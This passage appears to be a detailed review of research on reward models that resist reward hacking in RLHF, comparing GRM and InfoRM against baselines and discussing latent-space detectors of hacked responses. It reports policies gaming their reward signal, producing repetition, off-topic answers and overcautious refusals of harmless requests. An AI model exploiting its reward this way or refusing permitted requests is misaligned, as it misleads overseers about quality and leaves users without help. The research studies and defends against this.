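Yang and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons. They trained reward models starting from Gemma 2B, a small open chat model from Google, on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They measured accuracy on familiar data using 8,000 held-out pairs, and on unfamiliar data using HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

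The comparison includes the standard model and four other baselines, one of which is the frozen-backbone model discussed earlier. The margin method trains the model to give a larger score difference when the dataset's own ratings of the two responses are further apart. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models trained with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

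| Reward model | Familiar, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Familiar, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
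| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM is more accurate than the standard model in every column, and it was also more accurate on all three tests with 8,000 training pairs. With 40,000 pairs, GRM is more accurate on both unfamiliar sets than the standard model with 400,000, but slightly less accurate on familiar data.

The ensemble is a stronger baseline. With 400,000 pairs, it is 0.3 points ahead of GRM on MT-Bench and 3.0 points behind on HHH-Alignment, but neither difference is large enough to show which method is better. With 40,000 pairs, GRM is ahead on all three tests.

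### Which of these gains exceed sampling error?

HHH-Alignment shows the largest gains, but it is by far the smallest test, with about 200 comparisons. MT-Bench has about 3,300 human judgments. For HHH-Alignment, Yang and colleagues average the accuracy of its four parts. The standard errors below treat the two models' mistakes as independent.

| Test and training data | Approximate test pairs | GRM's gain over standard, in points | Standard error of the gain |
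|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 400K | 8,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Familiar, 40K | 8,000 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| HHH-Alignment, 400K | 200 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| HHH-Alignment, 40K | 200 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| MT-Bench, 400K | 3,300 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| MT-Bench, 40K | 3,300 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

Relative to their standard errors, the gains are clearest on familiar data and MT-Bench with 40,000 training pairs. The 6.4-point gain on HHH-Alignment is only 1.5 standard errors.

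These standard errors are probably too large for HHH-Alignment, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. The uncertainty in the gain depends on how often exactly one model is right. If that happened on 30 of 200 pairs, a gain of about 6 points would mean that GRM was right on 21 of them and the other model on 9. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If it happened on 60 pairs, the split would be 36 to 24, and the chance of one at least that uneven would be about 15%. The published averages don't show which count is closer to the actual one.

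The error for MT-Bench is probably larger than the table suggests. Its judgments cover only 80 questions, so a model that happens to do well on one question can get many judgments right at once.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. A reward model trained again with a different seed would make somewhat different mistakes, and Yang and colleagues report one figure per method with no spread across seeds. Still, GRM leads at three training sizes and on three test sets, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

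### On RewardBench, much of the gain is in reasoning

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B with both sizes of training set. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter GRM from Llama 3 on a different collection of about 700,000 pairs and compared it with FsfairX, which has the same base model and training data.

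The table shows selected results. "GRM, linear" is the version with a linear reward head like the standard model's.

| Base model, training pairs | Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400K | Standard | 68.2 | 95.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 65.3 |
| | Label smoothing | 70.6 | 94.4 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| | GRM, linear | 71.5 | 96.1 | 40.1 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
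| Gemma 2B, 40K | Standard | 64.5 | 95.8 | 37.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| | GRM, linear | 69.5 | 94.7 | 40.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| | GRM, linear, DPO without a reference | 61.7 | 94.7 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 400K | Standard | 76.3 | 96.6 | 52.4 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| | GRM, linear | 79.5 | 97.8 | 54.6 | 86.3 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 40K | Standard | 68.2 | 89.7 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 57.9 |
| | Label smoothing | 72.1 | 94.1 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
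| | GRM, linear | 78.3 | 96.7 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, about 700K | FsfairX | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| | GRM | 87.0 | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 |

The standard error of a difference in the average is about 1.0 to 1.2 points, so every gain of the linear GRM with the SFT loss exceeds two standard errors. The default GRM, with its larger head, did less well with 400,000 pairs. It scored 77.6% on Mistral 7B, only 1.3 points above the standard model, and 70.8% on Gemma 2B, about the same as label smoothing and the ensemble.

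About 60% of GRM's 10-point gain on Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, the most striking result in the table, comes from reasoning, where the standard model scored only 57.9%. Label smoothing alone raised that score to 79.7%. The standard model may have done unusually badly on this category, in which case almost any change to the training could have helped. Over the other three categories, GRM's average gain is about 5 points, which is still substantial and larger than label smoothing's.

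Reasoning scores also vary erratically across the tables. The linear GRM on Gemma 2B scored 77.0% with 40,000 pairs and 69.3% with ten times as many. Label smoothing on Mistral 7B fell from 79.7% to 72.3% with the same increase in data. RewardBench's math problems may partly explain this. They pair correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by a language model, so a small change in which style a reward model prefers could flip many results at once.

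GRM's worst result has the same source. With 40,000 pairs on Gemma 2B, the linear version trained with the reference-free DPO loss scored 2.8 points below the standard model on average. It did better on Chat-Hard and safety, but its reasoning accuracy fell by 13.6 points, to 51.2%. The linear head can't be the only cause, because the SFT version with the same head scored 69.5% on reasoning.

The label-smoothing formula printed in the appendix only multiplies the standard loss by 0.8, because both of its terms contain the same score difference. This is most likely a misprint. But if the code used the same formula, the label-smoothing model would be nearly a second run of the standard model, and the 12-point gap between them in reasoning on Gemma 2B would be due to random variation between training runs.

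Chat-Hard is more relevant to spurious cues because many of its wrong responses look attractive. GRM's gains there are small. The models in the table trained with the SFT loss improve by 1.7 to 3.5 points, and each gain has a standard error of about 3 points. Both Gemma 2B models are wrong more often than right in this category.

### Unfamiliar in what way?

Yang and colleagues count their three external test sets as out of distribution because the prompts and responses differ from those in Unified-Feedback. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants a reward model to work on new kinds of requests, but it doesn't measure how hard the new data are. In math experiments by a different Yang and colleagues, who developed CausalRM, InfoRM was 16 points more accurate on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones. The unfamiliar sets include several collections of short arithmetic word problems,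 such as SVAMP and MAWPS, which may be easier to judge.

Reward hacking involves a more specific change in the data, because training a policy against GRM selects for responses that GRM scores wrongly. The responses in HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench were not selected this way, since they were all fixed before GRM was trained.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares the design of reward-model benchmarks. RewardBench, RM-Bench and reWordBench, which rewrites existing test inputs, all reuse prompts from earlier datasets and test only choices between two responses. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts written by people, and the reward model must pick the best of more than two responses. This is harder because the model fails if it scores any other response above the best one. If a model had an independent 80% chance of ranking the best response above each of three others, it would pick the best one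 only 51% of the time.

Even this selects responses less strongly than best-of-400 sampling or PPO. An accuracy test closer to those conditions would sample several hundred responses to each prompt, pair the reward model's highest-scoring response with a random one, and have people or a gold model judge which is better. This would test the standard and regularized models each on the responses most likely to expose their own errors.

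The planted-phrase experiment in the CausalRM work comes closest to testing InfoRM under a relevant shift, and InfoRM lost much less accuracy than the standard model. This is better evidence for the bottleneck than the gain on AlpacaEval, because the experimenters knew which cue had changed. However, the experiment used only one phrase and didn't involve optimizing a policy that might have found others.

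### Stronger base models and newer tests

GRM's gain on RewardBench persists with stronger base models. With the larger training sets, the gain is 3.3 points for Gemma 2B, 3.2 for Mistral 7B and 2.3 for Llama 3 8B. As a share of the remaining errors, it grows slightly, from 10% to 14% and then 15%.

The 8B comparison, however, is less controlled than the others. A different team trained FsfairX, so its learning rate, batch size and maximum text length may differ from GRM's even though the base model and data are the same. Nearly two thirds of GRM's advantage again comes from reasoning. Testing whether the gain persists with cleaner data would require holding the base model fixed and varying only the quality of the labels. Yang and colleagues did vary label noise, but they measured the quality of policies optimized with those reward models, not the reward models' preference accuracy.

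A score of 87.0% on RewardBench was strong in 2024, ahead of the 85.9% that GPT-4 scored as a judge. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter model, RM-R1, at 91.4%. (The "GRM" in that title stands for "generative reward model", a language model that writes out its judgment, and is unrelated to the text-generation loss of Yang and colleagues.) Scores this high leave little room to separate good methods, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation. It also warns that the benchmark favors reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Such a bias would matter less for comparing GRM with FsfairX, since they share their training data, than for ranking either against other models.

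RM-Bench is harder, and GRM's public models do badly on its Hard pairs, where the 2-billion-parameter GRM tested by Shinoda and colleagues scored 45.7%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, only 129 of them in the chat section. Because several pairs share each prompt, it is safer to calculate the standard error from the number of prompts, which gives about 1.6 points when the four subject areas are weighted equally. GRM's score is therefore significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, and its 4-point deficit against FsfairX, with a standard error of 2.3 points, is suggestive but not conclusive. Higher scores are possible, since the RM-R1 models in *ReasonGRM* reach 70.4% and 76.7% on the Hard pairs, though those models are 16 times larger than this GRM and reason in writing before they judge.

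Scores like these can't show whether the text loss helped or hurt, because the public GRM models differ from competing models in base model and training data. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* reports that another kind of regularization beat the best 8-billion-parameter reward models by more than 5% on complex preference tasks, but this result has the same problem because high-quality data also contributed to it. Nobody seems to have published RewardBench 2 or reWordBench results comparing a GRM or InfoRM model with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the regularizer. For GRM, the best-controlled evidence is still the original comparison on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, by the team that proposed the method.

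## Do they reduce reward hacking when a policy is optimized against them?

In simulations where a gold model measures true quality, quality kept rising with InfoRM and GRM after it had begun to fall with a standard reward model. With human preference data, InfoRM's advantage depends on the prompts and on the method it is compared with. On prompts about avoiding harm, a standard reward model with a KL penalty sometimes did better than InfoRM. All of these results come from the teams that proposed the methods, and neither team compared its method with the other's.

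### InfoRM against a simulated judge

Miao and colleagues trained their gold model from Vicuna-7B on 20,000 preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and preferences. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 10,000 AlpacaFarm demonstrations. It wrote two new responses to each instruction in the 20,000 pairs, and the gold model labelled the better one. The team trained proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on these labels, and on a second version with 25% of them flipped at random. They then used PPO to optimize the policy against the proxies, in one pass over another 20,000 AlpacaFarm instructions.

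Late in training, the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, and the fall was worse with flipped labels. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without flipped labels.

The team also trained proxy reward models of different sizes on the flipped labels. Adding the bottleneck raised the final gold score more than enlarging the proxy did, and InfoRM's score still improved as the proxy grew.

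In another test, they ran PPO on prompts from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks that wasn't in the reward models' training data. The standard model's final gold score dropped sharply, while InfoRM's held up fairly well. But the gold model, like the reward models, was trained only on AlpacaFarm, so its scores on Flan are a less reliable guide to quality.

The most informative comparison is with a KL penalty, again with flipped labels. Raising the penalty's strength to 0.001 steadied the standard model's training, but stronger penalties lowered the final gold score. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. A weak penalty lets the policy continue past the peak gold score, while a strong one stops it before it gets there.

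InfoRM reached a higher gold score than the standard reward model at every KL penalty strength shown. Its policies may have given shorter answers simply because they moved less from their starting point, but if that were InfoRM's only benefit, a well-chosen KL penalty should have let the standard model match its score.

### GRM under best-of-n and PPO

Yang and colleagues used Gemma 2B as the policy. Their gold model was an existing reward model, built on Mistral 7B Instruct and fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to relabel 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, then trained proxies based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on the relabelled pairs.

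For the best-of-n test, each proxy chose among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and the gold model scored its choices. At n = 405, the KL divergence is 5 nats. GRM's gold score rose over the whole range with both base models. With the 7B proxies, it reached about 1.5 above the starting point, compared with about 0.5 for the standard model. If these scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1.0 means the gold model would typically prefer GRM's choice with 73% probability.

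Gold scores for some of the other methods, including the standard 7B model, leveled off or fell only beyond about 4 nats (roughly 150 samples), so stopping earlier would have recovered little of the gap.

In a harsher test, Yang and colleagues ran PPO for one pass over 20,000 prompts with no KL penalty, using the same settings for every reward model. GRM's gold and proxy scores rose together. The other methods' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose.

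The other methods included the margin loss and ensembles of three reward models, which used either the average or the minimum of the three scores. Under best-of-n, the margin loss and both kinds of ensemble helped, particularly the ensembles that used the minimum, but they all helped less than GRM.

Under PPO, taking the minimum of the three models' scores could fail badly. When a user asked how to get a kite into the air, the policy trained with the minimum wrote a few words and then kept repeating the same fragments, while the policy trained with the average gave sensible advice. The minimum protects against a bad response only if at least one model scores it low, and models with the same base and training data may all score the same nonsense too highly.

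With 25% of the labels flipped, most methods' gold scores showed more severe overoptimization than with clean labels. GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 under both best-of-n and PPO and did not fall much afterwards.

Label smoothing did worse than the other baselines in both tests with Mistral 7B, and its gold score fell rapidly. Yet on RewardBench, with the same base model and 40,000 training pairs, it beat the standard model by 3.9 points. The training data were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

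Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the PPO policies' responses to 100 prompts. With the Gemma 2B reward models, the GRM policy won 68%, tied 5% and lost 27% against the standard reward model's policy. With the Mistral 7B reward models, it won 73%, tied 6% and lost 21%. The 41-point margin with Gemma has a standard error of about 9 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

A bigger limitation is the policy that GRM was compared with. The standard policy had trained without a KL penalty until well after its gold score began to fall, so the GRM policy could win by avoiding the same collapse. The GPT-4o comparison doesn't show whether the GRM policy was better than Gemma 2B was before PPO, so the gold score is the only evidence on that question.

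### What the gold models can miss

If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the simulation records the exploit as an improvement. Suppose both models give an extra point to answers written in a confident tone. A policy that learns to write in that tone gains a point from both models, whether or not its answers are right.

This is a particular concern for GRM's 7B experiments, because the gold model and the proxy had the same base model and size. The gold model was also trained on the collection that supplied the proxies' data. InfoRM's simulation is better in this respect because its gold model was much larger than the proxies and came from a different model family, although the proxies' training data reused the gold model's instructions.

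The overlap may favor GRM over a standard proxy, even though both had it, because the text-generation loss keeps GRM's hidden states closer to the pretrained features that the gold model also started from. GRM might therefore agree with the gold model more often for reasons unrelated to quality. Its advantage was larger with Mistral 7B than with Gemma 2B, which is consistent with this, but a larger model may also have better features to preserve. Repeating the 7B experiment with a gold model from another family would help separate these explanations.

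Randomly flipped labels are also an easy kind of noise to handle, because they weaken every cue without favoring any, whereas people's errors can be systematic. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the longer response was better in 900. If annotators wrongly picked the longer response in the other 100, only 10% of the labels would be wrong, but length would match every label and quality would match 90%. Neither simulation includes such errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not reflect real preferences and recommend repeating the test with human labels.

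### InfoRM with human preference data

Miao and colleagues also trained reward models on human preferences, with Vicuna-7B as both the starting policy and the base of the reward models. They used Anthropic-RLHF-HH for dialogue and comparisons of Reddit summaries for summarization. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

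The opponents included an ensemble, which lowered its average score when its members disagreed, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models to form one model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won, tied and lost against each opponent.

| Test prompts | Policy before PPO | Standard | Standard with KL penalty | Ensemble | WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
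| Anthropic-Helpful | 57.0 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 54.5 / 33.5 / 12.0 | 49.0 / 31.5 / 19.5 | 43.1 / 33.1 / 23.8 | 41.1 / 33.4 / 25.5 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 57.1 / 26.2 / 16.6 | 54.2 / 32.3 / 13.3 | 44.3 / 44.2 / 11.4 | 49.3 / 34.8 / 15.9 | 49.3 / 38.5 / 12.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | 48.9 / 30.8 / 20.2 | 45.1 / 31.4 / 23.5 | 38.5 / 35.2 / 26.3 | 37.3 / 37.8 / 24.9 | 30.3 / 40.5 / 29.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 73.1 / 17.3 / 9.5 | 70.4 / 17.9 / 11.6 | 68.6 / 21.5 / 9.8 | 61.4 / 28.1 / 10.5 | 63.1 / 18.6 / 18.3 |

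InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, but it led WARM by only about one point on AlpacaFarm, the only out-of-distribution test of the four.

The policy trained against the standard reward model was a weak baseline. On Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM led it by 42.5 points and led the policy before PPO by 41.0, so that training had apparently achieved very little. InfoRM's 15.6-point lead over WARM is a better measure of how much the bottleneck improves on a good alternative.

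The team also added the bottleneck to WARM and compared the combination with ordinary WARM. The combination won 47.6% of comparisons and lost 17.2% on Anthropic-Helpful, and won 67.9% and lost 7.9% on Anthropic-Harmless. Because both used weight averaging, this test better isolates the bottleneck's effect, and it suggests that the two methods reduce different errors.

### Tuning and the judge

Miao and colleagues tuned the baselines with some care. They tried three learning rates for the standard model and WARM. For the standard model with a KL penalty, they tried five penalty strengths at one learning rate, and two more learning rates at the best strength. The table reports the settings that gave InfoRM its lowest win rate. These were the same on all three dialogue test sets, and none was at the edge of the range searched.

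This tuning mattered because a poorly chosen learning rate could have doubled InfoRM's apparent advantage. At the best learning rate, InfoRM led WARM by 15.6 points on Anthropic-Helpful, but at a rate five times lower or twice as high, it led by over 31 points. GRM's PPO experiments used the same settings for every method, so some of the other reward models might have done better with different settings.

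GPT-4 was the only judge in the InfoRM comparisons, and its judgments may differ from people's. AI judges often favor longer answers, but policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model, so this bias would work against InfoRM. Other biases are harder to rule out. Miao and colleagues note that GPT-4's win rates depend on how its instructions are written. They also used GPT-4 to choose InfoRM's latent size and β.

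### On harmlessness, a KL penalty can match InfoRM

In 2025, Miao and colleagues repeated the dialogue experiments with four base models and a higher proportion of prompts about avoiding harm, so that the policies trained on roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The new paper also reprints the 2024 dialogue results, which include the first published win rates, and says their setting had twice as many helpfulness prompts and a lower risk of reward hacking.

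The table shows InfoRM's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a negative number means GPT-4 preferred the opponent more often. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of safety-related prompts not used in training.

| Base model | Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Standard | +44.6 | +39.5 | +56.0 | +57.9 |
| | Standard with KL penalty | +54.5 | +25.3 | +6.5 | +15.0 |
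| Llama 3 8B | Standard | +20.4 | +30.5 | +62.7 | +62.6 |
| | Standard with KL penalty | +51.0 | +45.8 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | +66.9 | +52.4 | +59.1 | +66.6 |
| | Standard with KL penalty | +61.4 | +48.1 | +4.7 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | +57.7 | +58.8 | +63.8 | +68.2 |
| | Standard with KL penalty | +47.4 | +25.3 | −8.1 | −4.0 |

On the two harmlessness sets, InfoRM led the unpenalized standard model by more than 55 points with every base model. Adding a KL penalty to the standard model removed most of that lead, and with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, InfoRM then lost slightly more often than it won.

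On the other two sets, InfoRM stayed far ahead. With Llama 3, its lead grew when the standard policy was trained with a KL penalty, from 20.4 to 51.0 points on Anthropic-Helpful. The penalty had apparently made the standard policy worse on those prompts. It may have been about right for harmlessness but too strong for helpfulness. In that case, a weaker penalty might have balanced the two better, so these results don't show how well a KL penalty can work when it is well tuned.

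Adding a KL penalty to InfoRM seems to involve the same trade-off. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing InfoRM, with and without the KL penalty, to a third version that has a penalty in its latent space. With Llama 2, this third version led plain InfoRM by 4.0 points on Anthropic-Helpful and 22.9 on Anthropic-Harmless. It led InfoRM with a KL penalty by 44.0 and 5.8. The KL penalty therefore appears to have improved InfoRM's results on harmlessness but made them much worse on helpfulness.

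Miao and colleagues also tracked the policy's win rate against the starting policy during PPO. With the standard reward model, the win rate fell markedly late in training. With InfoRM, it held up on Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm. It declined somewhat on Anthropic-Harmless, which the team describes as residual hacking, so the bottleneck reduced hacking there but did not eliminate it.

### Ensembles and weight averaging

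Ensembles came closest to InfoRM on Anthropic-Helpful in the 2025 experiments. The best ensemble for each base model trailed InfoRM by 26.3 points with Llama 2, 20.1 with Mistral, 14.5 with Llama 3 and 12.8 with Qwen2.5. These gaps are much smaller than those for the KL-penalized model, but an ensemble runs several reward models for every response.

WARM's results were less consistent. It was the strongest opponent on Anthropic-Helpful in 2024, trailing InfoRM by 15.6 points. With Llama 2 in 2025, it trailed by 48.8 points, slightly more than the standard model did. Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the starting policies were similar, and the most obvious difference is the mix of prompts. The ranking changed so much between setups that it isn't a safe guide to how the methods would rank elsewhere.

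*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by the same group, examines hacked responses instead of win rates. It reports that, with Llama 3 8B and AlpacaFarm, ensembles and WARM left fewer hacked responses than a standard reward model but were still somewhat vulnerable to hacking. The group identified hacked responses by their position in InfoRM's latent space, so this result depends on how well InfoRM detects hacking.

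### How low a bar is the standard model?

Experiments by another group show that a small change can be enough to beat a standard reward model with no protection against reward hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with PPO and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to compare the results with the policy before PPO. They didn't test InfoRM or GRM.

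After one pass over the training data, the policy trained on the ordinary reward won 0.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjusting for response length, compared with 60.7% for the policy trained with WARM.

The best result, 70.8%, came from a method that left the reward model unchanged. Fu and colleagues replaced the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference. A response that scores 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.953, and one that scores 10 points above gets 0.99995. An extreme score is therefore worth hardly more than a good one, so the policy gains little by pursuing it.

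In a separate comparison, raising the strength of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the policy's win rate.

These results make the 68% and 73% win rates for GRM less impressive, because the opponent in both cases was a standard model with neither a KL penalty nor rescaled rewards. GRM's best-of-n results don't have this problem, because best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, and rescaling the scores for a prompt in this way doesn't change their order. GRM must therefore have ranked the responses better, at least according to the gold model.

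These experiments provide no equivalent best-of-n evidence for InfoRM. Its gains under PPO could come partly from better rankings and partly from a narrower range of scores, since the bottleneck pulls latent means toward zero. Applying the same transformation to the rewards from InfoRM and a standard model would help separate these effects. If InfoRM's advantage came only from limiting extreme rewards, most of it should disappear.

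### Were the runs long enough?

A gold score that is still rising when an experiment ends may fall later. Suppose a reward model's gold score follows the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues and peaks at 8 nats, or about 8,000 samples. At 5 nats, where Yang and colleagues stopped, it would have reached 96% of its peak and still be rising. GRM's curves therefore show that overoptimization starts later than with a standard model, but they don't rule out that it starts beyond 5 nats.

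The PPO simulations were also short. Both made a single pass over 20,000 prompts, which for InfoRM meant 1,250 batches of 16. The standard models failed within that time, so the runs do show a difference in robustness. Even delaying failure is useful, because it gives developers more room to stop training before quality falls. But InfoRM's late decline on Anthropic-Harmless shows that stability early in training doesn't guarantee stability later.

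The policies were also small, with 1.4 billion parameters in InfoRM's simulation, 2 billion in GRM's and 7 to 8 billion in InfoRM's experiments with human preferences. A more capable policy might find ways to raise its reward that a small one would not. Both papers list testing on larger models as future work.

A more decisive simulation would keep optimizing the policy against each reward model, including the regularized ones, until the gold score started to fall. The peak gold score would show how much real improvement each reward model can produce, and the KL divergence at the peak would show how far the policy can safely move from its starting point.

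## Can the bottleneck's latent space reveal or prevent reward hacking?

The latent space can reveal some kinds of reward hacking. In InfoRM's latent space, responses that GPT-4 labels as hacked tend to lie far from those the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Penalizing that distance during training also produced policies that GPT-4 preferred. But the distance depends only on what the latent vector encodes, so it can't be used to detect a bad response with an ordinary latent vector.

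### Hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues reported the pattern in 2024. They collected responses from a policy before and after PPO, passed them through InfoRM, and plotted the latent vectors. They used InfoRM here to analyze the responses, so the policy could have been trained against any reward model.

GPT-4 identified hacked responses by checking each response, alongside its prompt, for three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, or straying far from the question. When the policy had trained against a standard reward model, most of the responses GPT-4 flagged were far from the original model's responses in the latent space. Training against InfoRM produced far fewer outliers.

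The pattern held on 16 datasets, and on Anthropic-Harmless it also held across different InfoRM latent sizes and values of β. The same policies answered the prompts from all 16 datasets, so the results show that the pattern isn't limited to one kind of question, but they don't come from 16 separate training runs.

The plots used t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping near neighbors together. It doesn't preserve large distances, so a wide gap in a plot may be much narrower in the latent space.

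### The Cluster Separation Index

To put a number on the outliers, Miao and colleagues defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which takes three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's responses into clusters in the latent space, and find the centroid (the average position) of each cluster.
2. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance from each centroid to the nearest response from the original policy.
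3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in its cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 100 responses form a cluster of 60 at a distance of 0.5 and a cluster of 40 at a distance of 6. The index is 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 6 = 270. If the second cluster were also at 0.5, the index would be 50. The total grows with the number of responses, so two values are comparable only if their samples are the same size.

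On Anthropic-Helpful, the index for the policy trained against the standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index for the policy trained against InfoRM was much lower throughout.

The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. The published pseudocode appears to use the version in the Python library scikit-learn, which gives every isolated point the same label, so it would treat them all as one cluster. Two isolated responses at −6 and +6 would have a centroid at 0, possibly among the original responses, and would add almost nothing to the index. The CSI is therefore better suited to tight groups of similar failures, such as stock refusals, than to scattered ones.

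Miao and colleagues also turned the index into a rule for stopping training. At each check, the rule divides the size of the latest change in the index, up or down, by the average size of all earlier changes, and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. If earlier changes averaged 8 and the index then went from 50 to 270, the ratio would be 27.5 and training would stop.

The rule detects jumps but not slow drift. If the index rose by 20 at every check, the ratio would always be 1 and training would continue no matter how far the responses moved. The rule also triggers only after a jump has happened, so a developer would need to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has some delay and requires generating responses to test prompts during training.

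### A distance that accounts for normal variation

In their 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues replaced the index with measures based on Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the original responses vary in each direction. If μ is the average latent vector of the original policy's responses and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a latent vector s is

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

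Suppose the latent vector has two independent entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 among the original responses. A response that differs from the average by 2 in the first entry alone has a distance of 1. A response that differs by 0.5 in the second entry alone has a distance of 5, because the original responses hardly ever vary that much in that entry. Straight-line distance would instead place the first response farther from the average.

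With Llama 2 and AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance separated the responses GPT-4 had flagged from the rest. With straight-line distance, the groups overlapped heavily. This is a concern for the CSI, which uses straight-line distance, although clustering the responses first may partly compensate. Mahalanobis distance gave the same separation with four base models and prompts from 15 datasets. These distances came from the full latent space, so this evidence doesn't depend on how t-SNE draws the points.

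The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the successor to the CSI, is the share of the policy's responses that are statistical outliers. If the original latent vectors are normally distributed, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per entry. With 128 entries, the squared distance averages 128 and exceeds about 168 1% of the time, so a response above about 168 is an outlier at the suggested threshold of p < 0.01. A policy that hasn't changed should have a MOP of about 1%.

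Two details in the footnotes make that 1% uncertain. The team first removed original responses that lay outside a high-probability region, to make the rest look more normally distributed. The removed responses were ordinary outputs of the original policy, but the test would probably flag many of them. The team also applied a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors, partly to make hacked responses stand out more. Running the test on a fresh batch of the original policy's responses would measure the real false-alarm rate.

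For policies trained against the standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. With Llama 2, stopping training when MOP indicated hacking gave a much better policy than training to the end, and a better one than training with a KL penalty. This test is useful because GPT-4 compared the final policies without using the latent space. But the standard policy was already known to deteriorate late in training, so stopping at almost any earlier point might have helped. A comparison with stopping at a fixed step would show how much MOP contributed.

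### Penalizing the distance during training

If hacked responses have large distances, a developer can also discourage them directly. Miao and colleagues call their penalty IBL, for "information bottleneck latent" regularization. The policy maximizes

r(x, y) − γ D(s),

where s is the latent vector of the response and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

At γ = 0.1, the setting that worked best, small changes incur very little penalty. When the latent vector has 128 entries, the original policy's responses have an average squared distance of 128. Moving a response at that distance by one standard deviation, in a direction where it was previously average, raises D from 11.31 to 11.36 and lowers the reward by 0.004 points. Moving it ten standard deviations raises D to 15.1 and lowers the reward by 0.38 points. The policy can therefore improve its answers in ordinary ways with almost no penalty,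 and is penalized mainly for extreme latent vectors. How strong a 0.38-point penalty is depends on the scale of the rewards.

A KL penalty is computed from token probabilities, so it can penalize a policy for switching to a different but equally good wording, even if InfoRM gives both wordings the same latent vector. Miao and colleagues argue that this restricts the policy unnecessarily and that IBL leaves it more freedom. IBL also doesn't require running the original model during training, since μ and Σ can be computed once beforehand and InfoRM already produces the latent vector when it scores a response.

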